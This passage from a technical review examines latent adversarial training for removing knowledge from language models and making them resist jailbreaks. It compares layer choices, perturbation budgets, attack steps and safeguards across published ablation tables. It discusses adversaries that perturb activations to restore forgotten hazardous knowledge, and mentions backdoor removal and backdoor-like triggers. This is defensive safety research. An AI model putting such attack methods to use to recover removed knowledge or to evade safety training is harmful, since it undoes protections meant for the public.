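The choice of layer has a similar effect in safety training. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses a latent adversary to make Qwen3-8B resist jailbreaks. When the adversary attacked only one layer at a time, layers 8–16 gave the largest drop in successful jailbreaks, while the embeddings and the final layers did much worse.

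| Source | Task and model | What worked | What worked poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Forgetting a real person, Llama-3-8B | Shallow layers; layer 4 in the main runs | Embeddings and deep layers |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Forgetting invented authors, Llama-2-7B | Layer 10 | Layers 0–2 and 20–30 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Forgetting weapons knowledge with RMU, Zephyr-7B | The layer before the one RMU reads | Two layers before, unless the budget was smaller |
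| *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* | Resisting jailbreaks, Qwen3-8B | Layers 8–16 | Embeddings and final layers |

Across the sweeps, attacking the embeddings or the last layers works poorly, and all the good layers are in the first half of the network. The choices of layer 4 and layer 10 conflict less than they seem to, because Yuan and colleagues used layer 4 without claiming that it beats layer 10. There is a clearer disagreement about the layers just above the embeddings. Yuan and colleagues favour shallow layers, but layers 0–2 were among the worst in the AGTAO sweep.

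Several differences between the experiments could explain a gap between layers 4 and 10. Yuan and colleagues removed facts about famous people, which appeared many times in the pretraining data. Li, Zhang and colleagues removed invented biographies that they had recently added by fine-tuning, which the model may store differently. The models, forget losses and types of norm budget also differed.

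The best layer also doesn't transfer easily to other models or methods. Li, Zhang and colleagues used layer 10 of 32 (31% depth) for their 7-billion-parameter model but layer 4 of 26 (15%) for Gemma-2-2B. For removing private information without an adversary, *PrivUn* (2026) recommends starting much deeper, at layer 20 of 28. Changes near the output made the forgetting shallow, and overly aggressive changes made the model less useful.

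Attacking several layers at once avoids having to choose one, and Sheshadri and colleagues typically got better results that way. They gave each layer its own norm budget, and used layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to remove backdoors. In the Qwen3-8B experiments, an adversary at the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 reached a given level of protection in fewer steps than an adversary at any single layer. With a separate budget $\epsilon$ at each of four layers, the combined perturbation can have a length of $\sqrt{4}\,\epsilon=2\epsilon$. The same published value of $\epsilon$ therefore allows a stronger attack in a multi-layer method than in a single-layer one.

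### How large a perturbation to allow

A toy example shows why a larger norm budget can destroy neighbour knowledge. Suppose a model recalls a fact when the fact's score exceeds a threshold. The fact to be forgotten scores 2, and a benign neighbour scores 3. The adversary can raise the forget score by up to $\epsilon$, so training must raise the threshold to $2+\epsilon$ to keep the fact suppressed. Once $\epsilon$ reaches 1, this threshold suppresses the neighbour too.

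| Norm budget $\epsilon$ | Threshold needed | Neighbour's score minus threshold | Neighbour recalled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adversary) | 2.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | No |

*An invented example, not measurements from a model.*

The adversary never attacks the neighbouring fact, but the model still loses it at any budget of 1 or more because the same threshold applies to both facts. The model would keep a fact from an unrelated field that scores 8 at any budget below 6, so a broad exam such as MMLU can miss the damage.

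The budget of 0.5 can also cause a loss that a benchmark with one wording per fact would not record. Suppose an awkwardly worded question lowers the neighbour's score from 3 to 2.3. Without the adversary, the model still answers, because 2.3 exceeds the threshold of 2. With a budget of 0.5, the threshold is 2.5, so the model fails on that wording even though it still answers the standard question.

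Real training can also lower the forget score itself. If training reduced it from 2 to 0, a threshold of 1.5 would be enough to withstand a budget of 1.5, and the neighbour would survive. The retain loss encourages this more selective solution, but only if the retain texts resemble the neighbour. Without such texts, raising the threshold satisfies the objective just as well.

The budget applies to activations, so its effect on a score depends on how sensitive the score is to them. For a small perturbation, the largest possible increase is

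$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\nabla s\cdot\delta=\epsilon\,\|\nabla s\|_2$$

where $\nabla s$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. If the gradient is four times as long at one layer as at another, a budget of 0.5 at the first does as much as a budget of 2 at the second. The same $\epsilon$ can therefore be harmless at one layer and destructive at another.

### When a large budget stops the forgetting

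In the toy example, a larger norm budget makes the model lose more neighbour knowledge but never prevents forgetting. When Sheshadri and colleagues added the adversary to RMU, however, too large a budget stopped the model from unlearning successfully. They needed a smaller budget when the attack was applied two layers before the layer RMU reads than when it was applied one layer before.

They do not explain this, but the structure of the loss suggests a reason. A perturbation two layers down passes through an extra layer before RMU reads the result, so it has more chance to grow. Call the change that reaches RMU's layer $\delta'$. The forget loss is then

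$$\|h+\delta'-c\,u\|_2^2$$

where $h$ is the unperturbed activation and $c\,u$ the random target. Even if training moved $h$ exactly to the target, the loss would still be $\|\delta'\|^2$. With $c=6.5$, a change of length 6.5 would leave a loss of 42.25, the same as an unperturbed activation of zero. Since the adversary finds a new perturbation for every batch, the weight updates would partly chase a moving disturbance.

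A large norm budget may suppress neighbouring knowledge along with the forget set, or it may prevent the forgetting while the weights still change. A developer who measured only retained ability might mistake the second outcome for a harmless adversary, so any budget sweep needs to measure both forgetting and retained ability.

### What the published budget sweeps show

The norm budgets behind the published costs are difficult to compare. Yuan and colleagues don't give the value they used, and neither do Li, Zhang and colleagues. Sheshadri and colleagues don't publish the sweeps they used to choose theirs.

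*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* reports a sweep of its latent adversary's L2 budget. The success rate of jailbreaks fell steadily as the budget grew, with clearly diminishing returns above 1. The paper concludes that the method is not sensitive to the exact value within the useful range. That conclusion is based on attack success, and in unlearning the loss of neighbour knowledge could keep growing after the benefit has levelled off. In the toy example, each extra unit of budget raises the threshold by the same amount, whether or not a real attacker could use that unit. The value of 1 is also specific to that method and its choice of layers, so it isn't a sensible default for unlearning.

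*MLLMEraser* (2025) studies a more distant case, unlearning in models that handle both images and text. It steers activations at inference time and leaves the weights unchanged. A larger perturbation budget strengthened forgetting, but a small one already gave strong forgetting and preserved usefulness well. The method uses a budget of 16/255, partly to avoid overly noisy gradients. Because the perturbation only helps to find a steering direction, these results do not show how the budget affects a model trained against the perturbation.

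The closest evidence on retained ability comes from Dang and colleagues, who varied $c$, the length of the random target in RMU. A larger $c$ lowered WMDP scores faster and further, but it also significantly lowered MMLU. Their rescaled version of RMU shows this trade-off only at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B.

| | Original model | Plain RMU | RMU with rescaled target |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 28.8 | 23.7 |
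| WMDP security | 43.5 | 28.8 | 26.5 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 56.8 | 55.0 |

*Percentage scores. Neither version has an inner adversary.*

The rescaled target lowered scores by another 5.1 points on biology, 2.3 on security and 1.8 on MMLU. Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary lowered RMU's scores by 6.9 points on biology, 4.0 on security and 1.2 on MMLU. Like a larger attack budget, a longer target makes the model forget more and lowers its general ability, but it needs no attack steps. Comparing the longer target with the adversary at equal forgetting would show whether the adversary is worth its compute.

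### L2, L-infinity and whitened budgets

An L2 budget limits the total length of the perturbation, while an L-infinity budget limits each component separately. Yuan's and Sheshadri's teams use L2. Li, Zhang and colleagues use L-infinity, and their adversary moves each component up or down by a fixed amount according to the sign of its gradient:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L})\big)$$

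Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The adversary raises the unlearning loss, which serves the same purpose as lowering the prediction loss on the forget text.

L2 and L-infinity budgets are on very different scales. The activations of Llama-2-7B have 4,096 components, so a perturbation that reaches the L-infinity limit $\epsilon$ in every component has an L2 length of $\sqrt{4096}\,\epsilon=64\epsilon$. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 therefore allows a perturbation of L2 length 6.4, almost as long as RMU's usual target. An L2 adversary can concentrate its entire budget on a few components, whereas an L-infinity adversary does best by changing nearly all of them. For a small perturbation, the largest increase in a score $s$ under L-infinity is $\epsilon\,\|\nabla s\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

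The result also depends on whether the limit applies to each token or to the whole text. If each of 256 tokens can have a perturbation of length $\epsilon$, the perturbation of the whole text can be up to $16\epsilon$ long. A published budget is only useful if the paper also gives the norm, the layer and the unit it applies to.

Neither norm accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction, so a change of the same length can be ordinary in one direction and very unusual in another. Sheshadri and colleagues tested a budget that adjusts for this in the Harry Potter experiment. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, on activations from the original passages and their generic rewrites. They then limited the perturbation in a "whitened" space, where every direction has the same spread, and converted it back before adding it to the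 model. If activations have a standard deviation of 5 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a whitened budget of 1 allows a change of up to 5 in the first and only 0.1 in the second.

| | Contrastive version | With adversary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary L2 budget: MMLU | 45.6 | 43.9 | −1.7 |
| Ordinary L2 budget: average familiarity | 5.9 | 2.8 | −3.1 |
| Whitened budget: MMLU | 43.2 | 44.0 | +0.8 |
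| Whitened budget: average familiarity | 7.6 | 6.7 | −0.8 |

*Scores multiplied by 100. Familiarity is the average of the five Harry Potter tests, calculated from the published scores; lower is better.*

The two adversarial models ended with nearly the same MMLU, 44.0 and 43.9, but the one trained with the ordinary budget knew much less about Harry Potter. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the whitened version as weaker unlearning with a better trade-off in general ability. The trade-off is better when each model is compared with its own contrastive baseline, since the adversary raised MMLU by 0.8 points in the whitened version and lowered it by 1.7 in the ordinary one. But the whitened version's baseline had already lost more MMLU.

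The whitened runs also used LoRA matrices on all linear modules, so the budget wasn't the only difference between the runs. The lower starting point probably comes from LoRA, because the contrastive version has no adversary and so whitening can't affect it. Whitening might still help protect neighbour knowledge, since it steers the attack towards changes that real text could produce. Running both budgets with the same trainable weights would test whether it does.

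### How many attack steps

More attack steps usually bring the adversary closer to the worst perturbation the budget allows. With few steps, the budget may not limit the attack. If each step moves the perturbation by 0.5 and the budget is 5, six steps add at most 3 to its starting length. Raising the budget from 5 to 10 would then change nothing, but more or larger steps would strengthen the attack. Once the perturbation reaches the limit, further steps can only change its direction.

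Yuan and colleagues varied only the number of attack steps. As they added steps, the forget score first fell and then rose, so unlearning was weaker with too few or too many steps. The score stayed below that of the method without an adversary at every step count they tried.

They don't explain the rise, but the gradient-ascent loss may be the cause. Its gradient, $1-p$, shrinks as the attack raises $p$, the probability of the forgotten token. The gradient is 0.5 if a moderate attack raises $p$ to 0.5, but only 0.01, or 50 times smaller, if a stronger attack raises it to 0.99. Training therefore gets very little signal when the attack is most successful. NPO multiplies the same gradient by a weight that never exceeds 2, so it can't make up for a drop that large.

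Shrinking gradients may be only part of the explanation. Yuan and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales updates when gradients shrink, which would offset some of the effect. Many steps may also produce activations far from anything a real question causes, so that the model learns to suppress the fact only under those unusual conditions. If shrinking gradients do contribute, extra steps should do less harm to Sheshadri and colleagues' version of gradient ascent, because its gradient is $p$, which stays large when the attack succeeds.

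The sweep also included zero attack steps, where the perturbation is just a small random vector. Even then, the unlearned model scored lower on the forget questions than the one trained without any perturbation. Yuan and colleagues conclude that even such a vector can make the unlearning more robust.

A random vector is a very weak attack. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, its alignment with any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64. A small random perturbation therefore changes the score of a forgotten fact by roughly 1/64 as much as the best vector of the same length, and is equally likely to raise or lower it. The benefit at zero steps probably comes from training with noise, which may push the model to suppress the fact over a wider range of activations, rather than from recovering the fact.

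Some of the extra forgetting in the main results may therefore come from noise rather than from the inner search. The right control would be a random vector with the same norm as the final perturbation, which needs no attack passes. If this control gave most of the forgetting with less neighbour loss, a developer could skip the inner search and nearly all of its extra compute.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also swept the number of steps and found that four worked best, two fewer than Yuan and colleagues used. The attacks differ in more than step count. Under the sign update, four steps can move a component by at most $4\alpha$, so with a step size of a tenth of the budget, a perturbation starting at zero would get only 40% of the way to the limit. Li, Zhang and colleagues also switch the adversary off for part of training, so their model trains under attack on fewer updates than in Yuan and colleagues'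 runs.

### Limits of the sweeps

Yuan and colleagues ran both sweeps on a single unlearned model, whereas their main results average ten models. One RWKU neighbour question counts for about 1.8 points of a single model's score, so the adversary's effect on NPO in the main Llama-3 results equals three to seven questions for one person. Small differences between neighbouring layers or step counts could easily come from the answers to a few questions, or from the perturbation's random starting point. The broad pattern across 30 layers is more convincing than the exact position of the best one. The best layer for forgetting Stephen King may also not be the best for forgetting someone else.

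Sweeping one setting at a time also doesn't show how the settings interact. The step sweep changed only the number of steps, so it can't show whether a deep layer needs more steps or a larger budget than a shallow one. A grid over all three settings would show this, but it needs many runs. Scaling the budget to the typical activation length at each layer would reduce the number of runs, because the same relative budget could then be used at every depth.

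## Ablations of the safeguards that limit damage

A developer can limit the harm from an inner adversary by weakening it, with fewer attack steps or a smaller norm budget, but training against a weaker adversary also tends to remove less knowledge. Some teams instead keep the adversary strong and add a safeguard for retained ability. They test what the safeguard contributes with an ablation, in which they remove one part of the method and train again.

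### Why the adversary disturbs retention

Each weight update combines two gradients. The forget gradient $g_f$ and the retain gradient $g_r$ give the directions in which the forget loss and the retain loss rise fastest, and training steps the opposite way. With equal weights and step size $\eta$, the retain loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_r\approx-\eta\left(\|g_r\|^2+\|g_f\|\,\|g_r\|\cos\theta\right)$$

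where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. The first term always lowers the retain loss. If the cosine is negative, the second term raises it, and the two gradients conflict. The retain loss then rises overall whenever $\|g_f\|\cdot|\cos\theta|$ exceeds $\|g_r\|$.

Suppose the retain gradient has length 1 and its cosine with the forget gradient is −0.5. If the forget gradient has length 1, the update lowers the retain loss by $0.5\eta$. If the forget gradient has length 3, the update raises the retain loss by $0.5\eta$, even though the objective still includes a retain loss.

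An inner adversary can lengthen the forget gradient in this way. NPO protects ability by shrinking the weight on its gradient almost to zero as the model forgets, but an attack that restores the text's original probability brings the weight back to 1. The model then receives large forget updates late in training, when plain NPO would hardly be changing it. The attack may also turn the forget gradient towards the opposite direction from the retain gradient, if it revives the fact through parts of the network that benign facts also use.

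Early training carries a different risk. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) retain loss starts at its minimum because the model still matches the original, so its gradient is zero and it has no effect on the first update. Large forget steps can push the model far from its starting point before the retain loss takes effect, and the correction may then overshoot. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe early unlearning as a high-variance phase in which an adversary worsens gradient oscillations and can cause the model's useful ability to collapse.

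### Penalising conflicting gradients

Their method, AGTAO, deals with conflict by adding a penalty to the objective:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{AO}}=\mathbb{1}[g_f\cdot g_r<0]\left(\frac{1-\cos\theta}{2}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The penalty is zero when the gradients are perpendicular or point the same way. With the published setting, $\gamma=1$, it jumps to 0.5 as soon as the angle passes 90 degrees, then rises linearly as the cosine falls, reaching 0.75 at a cosine of −0.5 and 1 when the gradients are exactly opposite. Its slope with respect to the cosine is therefore the same for slight and severe conflicts. With $\gamma=2$, the slope would be twice as steep for opposite gradients as for nearly perpendicular ones.

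The angle depends on gradients, so minimising the penalty exactly requires differentiating through a gradient calculation. This takes extra backward computation and memory, even in updates without an attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues list the adversary's overhead as a limitation but don't report training times.

Their adversary also maximises the whole unlearning objective, including the penalty. Taken literally, this rewards perturbations that make the forget and retain gradients conflict, as well as those that bring back the forgotten text. The model would then train against the kind of attack most likely to damage retention, but every attack step would require second derivatives.

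The ablation used Llama-2-7B-chat and the TOFU task of forgetting 10% of the invented authors. Forget quality is the logarithm of the p-value, so the best possible score is zero. The memory score averages four measures of how much of the forgotten text the model still reproduces. Utility is TOFU's combined score for retained authors, real authors and world facts. A gibberish classifier scores fluency.

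| Version | Forget quality | Memory score | Utility | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −46.91 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Full method | −9.43 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Without the conflict penalty | −10.00 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Hard projection in place of the penalty | −11.39 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Without the adversary | −31.59 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

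*Averages of three evaluations, published without standard errors.*

With an adversary present, removing the penalty lowered utility from 0.59 to 0.39 and fluency from 0.90 to 0.31, but barely changed forgetting. Utility is a harmonic mean of three components, so a single weak one can lower it sharply. If all three started at 0.59, one of them falling to 0.23 would produce the whole drop. The loss could be spread across the components, or it could be mostly in the retained authors, who resemble the forgotten ones most closely.

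The hard projection deletes the conflicting part of the forget gradient outright:

$$g_f\;\leftarrow\;g_f-\frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

The projection recovered most of the lost fluency but only 0.08 of the 0.20 lost in utility. It corrects one update at a time, whereas the penalty also pushes the model toward weights where the two gradients no longer conflict. The projection also protects only the retain texts in the current batch, and Li, Zhang and colleagues used batches of one text, with gradients accumulated over eight steps.

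The hard-projection version has exactly the same utility, fluency and privacy scores as projected-gradient unlearning, a separate baseline with no adversary. This may be a coincidence, or someone may have copied figures between tables, so these scores may not be reliable.

### What the ablation leaves out

Removing the adversary left utility at 0.58 and lowered forget quality from −9.43 to −31.59. The version without the adversary had a memory score of 0.94, slightly above the original model's 0.91, so by that measure it forgot nothing and would be expected to keep its utility. The equal utility scores therefore don't show that the adversary improves forgetting without reducing utility.

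AGTAO's forget loss has the same form as SimNPO, the variant of NPO that needs no reference model. The paper's separate SimNPO run with a retain loss can therefore substitute for the missing ablation, which would remove both the adversary and the penalty.

| | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Without conflict penalty | Utility 0.52, fluency 0.21, memory 0.20 | Utility 0.39, fluency 0.31, memory 0.03 |
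| With conflict penalty | Utility 0.58, fluency 0.81, memory 0.94 | Utility 0.59, fluency 0.90, memory 0.01 |

*The upper-left cell comes from the SimNPO baseline, whose settings may differ from those of the other three.*

Without the penalty, the adversary lowered utility by 0.13, a quarter of the utility SimNPO had retained, and lowered the memory score from 0.20 to 0.03. Fluency was poor with or without the adversary, so the adversary is not the main cause of the gibberish. With the penalty, the same adversary appears to cause no loss of ability.

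The lower-left cell is the strange result. SimNPO alone removed most of the knowledge, but adding a penalty that should only steer the updates apparently blocked nearly all of the forgetting. This could happen if almost every useful forgetting step on TOFU conflicts with the retain gradient, but that doesn't explain why forgetting returned in full, with no loss of utility, when the adversary was added.

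The privacy score doesn't fit either. It averages the results of three attacks that try to tell whether the model trained on a text, and a value near 1 means they succeed. The original model scores 0.98. The version without the adversary still assigns high probability to the forgotten answers, so it should score about as high, but it scored 0.21. At least one of these figures is probably wrong. The main results table also gives one gradient-ascent run a memory score of 1.44, although the four measures behind the score normally run from 0 to 1.

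Even the full method falls short of TOFU's own standard. Its forget quality of −9.43 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00008 if the logarithm is natural, and less if it is base ten, far below the 0.05 threshold that Zhang and colleagues use for meaningful forgetting. The reason may be that the method suppresses too much. A model that never saw the forgotten authors has a memory score of 0.29, because it can guess parts of the answers, while AGTAO scores 0.01. The adversary seems to push the score well below that of a model that never saw the data, and the penalty does nothing to prevent this.

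Results on other benchmarks exist only for the full method. After it removed WMDP's security material from Zephyr-7B, MMLU went from 58.1 to 58.3. The score on the computer-security subject rose from 65 to 68, which would be three more correct answers on a 100-question test. On MUSE Books, the retained-knowledge score fell from 0.51 to 0.42, a loss of about 18%, so the safeguards did not always prevent damage. Without matching ablations, we can't tell how much of that loss the adversary caused.

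### Switching the adversary on late

AGTAO's other safeguard is a gate that controls when the adversary runs. The model trains without the adversary for the first of five epochs. Li, Zhang and colleagues then record the length of the gradient and set a threshold at 60% of that length, a percentage they chose by grid search. After that, the adversary runs only in updates where the gradient is shorter than the threshold.

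They use a small gradient as a sign that training has reached a flat, stable region. For NPO and SimNPO, it is also a sign that the model has forgotten the current texts, since both losses fade as the text becomes unlikely. The gate would therefore tend to open when the base method has finished its part. With unbounded gradient ascent, the gate might seldom open, because the gradient stays large after the model has forgotten.

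Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the whole gate, so the adversary attacked in every update. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of the warm-up from that of the threshold. Fluency fell from 0.90 to 0.75, which fits the claim that an early adversary destabilises training. The effect on forgetting was larger. Forget quality worsened from −9.43 to −20.44, and the memory score rose from 0.01 to 0.60, which means most of the knowledge stayed in place.

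So the gate mattered even more for removal than for fluency. This agrees with experiments in which too strong an attack weakened forgetting, such as Yuan and colleagues' sweep over attack steps. The always-on version therefore shows what happens when adversarial training goes badly, and a developer shouldn't take its loss of fluency as the usual effect of stronger forgetting.

The gate saves compute as well. With four attack steps and equal forget and retain batches, an attacked update takes three times the passes of a plain one. If the adversary ran in every update after the warm-up, the average over five epochs would be

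$$\frac{1+4\times 3}{5}=2.6$$

times the plain compute. If the gate opened in half of those updates, the average would be 1.8. Neither figure includes the conflict penalty or the gradient needed to check the gate.

### Ordinary fine-tuning and KL penalties

Sheshadri and colleagues use a simpler safeguard, mixing benign training, with the perturbation switched off, into their gradient-ascent, Harry Potter, jailbreak and backdoor runs. They call this one of two keys to stable training, but they publish no run without it, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

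The jailbreak experiments used two versions of the benign loss, cross-entropy on the answers in a benign dataset and a KL penalty. Suppose the original model gives one next word a probability of 70% and another 20%, and the dataset contains the less likely one. Cross-entropy raises the probability of that word even though nothing was wrong with the model. The KL penalty has no effect unless unlearning changes the original prediction.

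Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty preserves ability better than cross-entropy when the benign data is poor relative to the model, and they report that KL generally worked better in practice. We can't confirm this from the published runs, because they used cross-entropy on Llama-2 and KL on Llama-3. Compared with refusal training alone, adding the embedding and latent adversaries lowered the MT-Bench grade (out of 100) from 63.2 to 58.6 on Llama-2 and from 83.6 to 82.9 on Llama-3. Both drops are within about one standard error. The Llama-3 model also lost 2.6 points of MMLU, so a KL penalty doesn't fully prevent the loss of ability.

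In their RWKU experiments, Yuan and colleagues trained each adversarial method with a cross-entropy retain loss, with a KL retain loss and with neither, which allows a rough ablation of the retain loss. Across two models and two base methods, this gives eight comparisons. In seven of them, adding a retain loss raised the neighbour score but made the model forget less. The exception was gradient ascent with KL on Llama-3, where the model forgot more and the neighbour score fell.

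For NPO with an adversary, adding a retain loss preserved 1.2 to 2.2 points of neighbour knowledge for each point of forgetting lost. Cross-entropy preserved more neighbour knowledge than KL on Llama-3 but less on Llama-3.1. Including a retain loss seems to matter more than which of the two is used, though both reduce forgetting.

### Restricting the adversary's directions

A penalty or a retain loss corrects the update after the attack. Another option is to limit which perturbations the adversary may choose. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (Cai, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does this for an adversary that perturbs the model's weights instead of its activations. At each update, the adversary looks for a small weight change that raises the prediction loss on the forget set. The method then computes the retain gradient at the changed weights.

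Let $g_p$ be the gradient of the prediction loss on the forget set. An unrestricted adversary with budget $\rho$ moves the weights by $\rho\,g_p/\|g_p\|$, which changes the retain loss by about

$$\rho\,\|g_r\|\cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between $g_p$ and $g_r$. A positive cosine means damage here, whereas a negative one meant damage for AGTAO. The geometry is the same. AGTAO measures the gradient of a loss that falls as the model forgets, and Cai and colleagues use a loss that rises.

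Cai and colleagues found a positive cosine in every setting they measured. It was low when an image classifier had to forget a whole class, and high when a model had to forget random training examples or TOFU authors. The high value for TOFU makes sense because the forgotten and retained authors have the same kind of biography, so a weight change that damages one set tends to damage the other. It also fits the suspicion that nearly all useful forgetting steps on TOFU conflict with retention.

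Their method, Retain-Orthogonal Surrogate Unlearning, removes the part of $g_p$ that points along the retain gradient and spends the whole budget on the remainder:

$$q=g_p-\frac{g_p\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r,\qquad \delta=\rho\,\frac{q}{\|q\|}$$

To a first approximation, the restricted attack no longer changes the retain loss, but its effect on the forget loss is multiplied by $\sin\phi$. The adversary loses 13% of that effect at a cosine of 0.5 and 56% at a cosine of 0.9. The restriction therefore weakens the attack most where the two kinds of knowledge are most entangled, which is also where an unrestricted adversary does the most harm.

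The protection has two limits. Curvature can still raise the retain loss by at most $M\rho^2/2$, where $M$ bounds the curvature, so doubling the budget $\rho$ can quadruple this increase. The calculation also uses a batch of retain texts, not the full set. Cai and colleagues measured smaller errors with larger batches, so AGTAO's very small batches may partly explain why its hard projection improved utility so little.

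In the image experiments, the gain over an unrestricted adversary was largest for random forgetting, as expected from the mechanism. These results provide little evidence of how much a latent adversary harms retained ability. A latent perturbation changes only the activations of the forget texts, so it raises the retain loss only indirectly, through the weight update that follows. A comparable restriction on activations would have to remove from $\delta$ the directions that retained texts depend on, for example by projecting out the gradient of the retain loss with respect to retained activations.

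Sheshadri and colleagues tried a looser version of this idea on Harry Potter. Their whitened budget keeps the adversary close to the ways activations normally vary, without accounting for whether a direction matters for retained knowledge. MMLU rose by 0.8 points, 3.6 times the standard error of the gain, but the whitened adversary also achieved little. Only two of the five familiarity tests, basic and Spanish, improved by more than two standard errors.

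The original "Who's Harry Potter" method scored 43.7 on MMLU in these runs, compared with 46.3 in the main experiment. This difference supports the suspicion that the low-rank adapters, not the whitening, lowered the starting point. Despite the gain, the adversarial model ended 2.7 points below the original Llama-2-7B-chat.

### Random noise on the retain texts

All of these safeguards keep the inner search. Random noise needs no search, and the result at zero attack steps suggested that adding a small random vector to the forget activations already strengthens forgetting. Li, Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that a search finds something noise would miss. They compared their perturbations with vectors for ten named entities from the forget set and ten from the retain set. The cosine similarity was above 0.6 for the forget entities and near zero for the retained ones, while a random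 direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically reach about 0.016. This shows that the perturbations are specific, but not that training against them removes more than training against noise of the same length.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes Random Noise Augmentation, which adds a small Gaussian vector to the activations of each retain text during training and leaves the forget texts alone. This protects the model's answers to benign questions that happen to contain a word from the forget set. The RMU model that had unlearned the Challenger disaster failed on such a question, answering nonsense when asked about the letters in the word "Challenger".

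They explain such failures by analogy with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Unlearning teaches the model to link words from the forget set with disrupted activations, and those words then cause the disruption wherever they appear. If a stray forget word shifts the activations by small random noise with variance $\eta$ in every direction, the model's output shifts by a random amount with covariance

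$$\eta\,J^{\top}J$$

where $J$ describes how strongly the output responds to the activations. Halving that response halves the typical shift. Training on noisy retain activations encourages a smaller response. To second order, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ changes the expected retain loss to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_r(z+v)\big]\approx\ell_r(z)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2\ell_r(z)\big)$$

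where $z$ is the activation and $v$ the noise. The extra term is small where the loss is flat around $z$, so training favours weights that give similar answers to slightly disturbed retain texts.

The assumption of random noise is doubtful for RMU. Its training pushes the activations of forget texts towards one fixed vector, so a forget word may shift the activations in a consistent direction. Dang, Hoang and colleagues support the assumption by projecting the measured shifts onto their first two principal components, where they look roughly Gaussian and centred near zero. But activations have thousands of dimensions, so two components can't rule out a consistent shift in the others.

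The noise adds almost no compute, because drawing a random vector takes no forward or backward pass. Dang, Hoang and colleagues also claim that it significantly improves robustness to forget words while preserving forgetting and ordinary retained performance. However, the noise level is another setting to tune. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 4,096 components has a total length of about 0.64, and too much noise would give the retain loss a less precise target.

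Noise on retain texts could complement the inner adversary but can't replace it, because the noise doesn't make the forgotten knowledge harder to recover. Adversarial training suppresses the forget texts over a wider region of activations, while the usual retain loss protects benign texts only at their exact activations. Noise would extend that protection to a small region around each one. The combination remains a proposal, because the nine base methods that Dang, Hoang and colleagues study are versions of RMU, NPO, SimNPO and direct preference optimization, all without an inner adversary.

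## Reruns by other teams and whether the figures can be compared

Most of the figures reported so far come from teams testing an adversary they designed themselves. A team that runs another team's adversarial method as a baseline has no reason to favor it, but also has less reason to tune it. Four papers include such runs, and the adversary's measured effect on retained ability ranges from a small loss to a large gain.

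### The latent adversary as a rival's baseline

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared their gated method with a baseline they call latent adversarial training (LAT). They also ran plain RMU.

| Benchmark and measure | Original | RMU | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU: utility | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| TOFU: fluency | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| MUSE News: retained knowledge | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| MUSE News: fluency | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
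| MUSE Books: retained knowledge | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| MUSE Books: fluency | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| WMDP security: MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| WMDP security: MMLU computer security | 65 | 45 | 46 |
| WMDP security: MMLU college computer science | 50 | 49 | 50 |

*MMLU scores are percentages; the others run from 0 to 1. The models are Llama-2-7B-chat for TOFU, Llama-2-7B and ICLM-7B for MUSE, and Zephyr-7B for WMDP.*

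LAT scored below RMU in seven of the nine rows, but RMU had usually caused most of the loss. On TOFU, RMU lowered utility by 0.14, and LAT scored only 0.04 below RMU. A model retrained without the forgotten authors scored 0.58.

LAT also removed more knowledge than RMU, but this was hardly a benefit on MUSE. The target there is the score of the retrained model, which got 0.21 on questions about the removed news articles because it could guess some of the answers. RMU scored 0.05 and LAT 0.02, both far below that target. LAT also scored 0.03 lower than RMU on retained knowledge and 0.05 lower on fluency.

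The 1.2-point MMLU gap on Zephyr-7B exactly matches the one Sheshadri and colleagues reported when they added their adversary to RMU. This mildly supports their figure, but the exact match is probably luck. Li, Zhang and colleagues removed only security knowledge, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues removed biology and security knowledge together. Their 95% interval also ran from about zero to 2.5 points, so many other results would have agreed with it.

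It is also unclear what Li, Zhang and colleagues ran. They credit LAT to a 2025 paper by Alexandra Abbas and colleagues on how models represent refusal, which isn't about unlearning. The objective in their appendix is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LAT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log\big(1-P(y\mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*))\big)\big]$$

This formula is the forget loss from Sheshadri and colleagues' gradient-ascent runs, with the adversary added. It has no RMU term or retain loss. The run probably included a retain loss, because gradient ascent and NPO both scored 0.00 for utility on TOFU without one. But if the formula is otherwise right, plain RMU is the wrong baseline to subtract.

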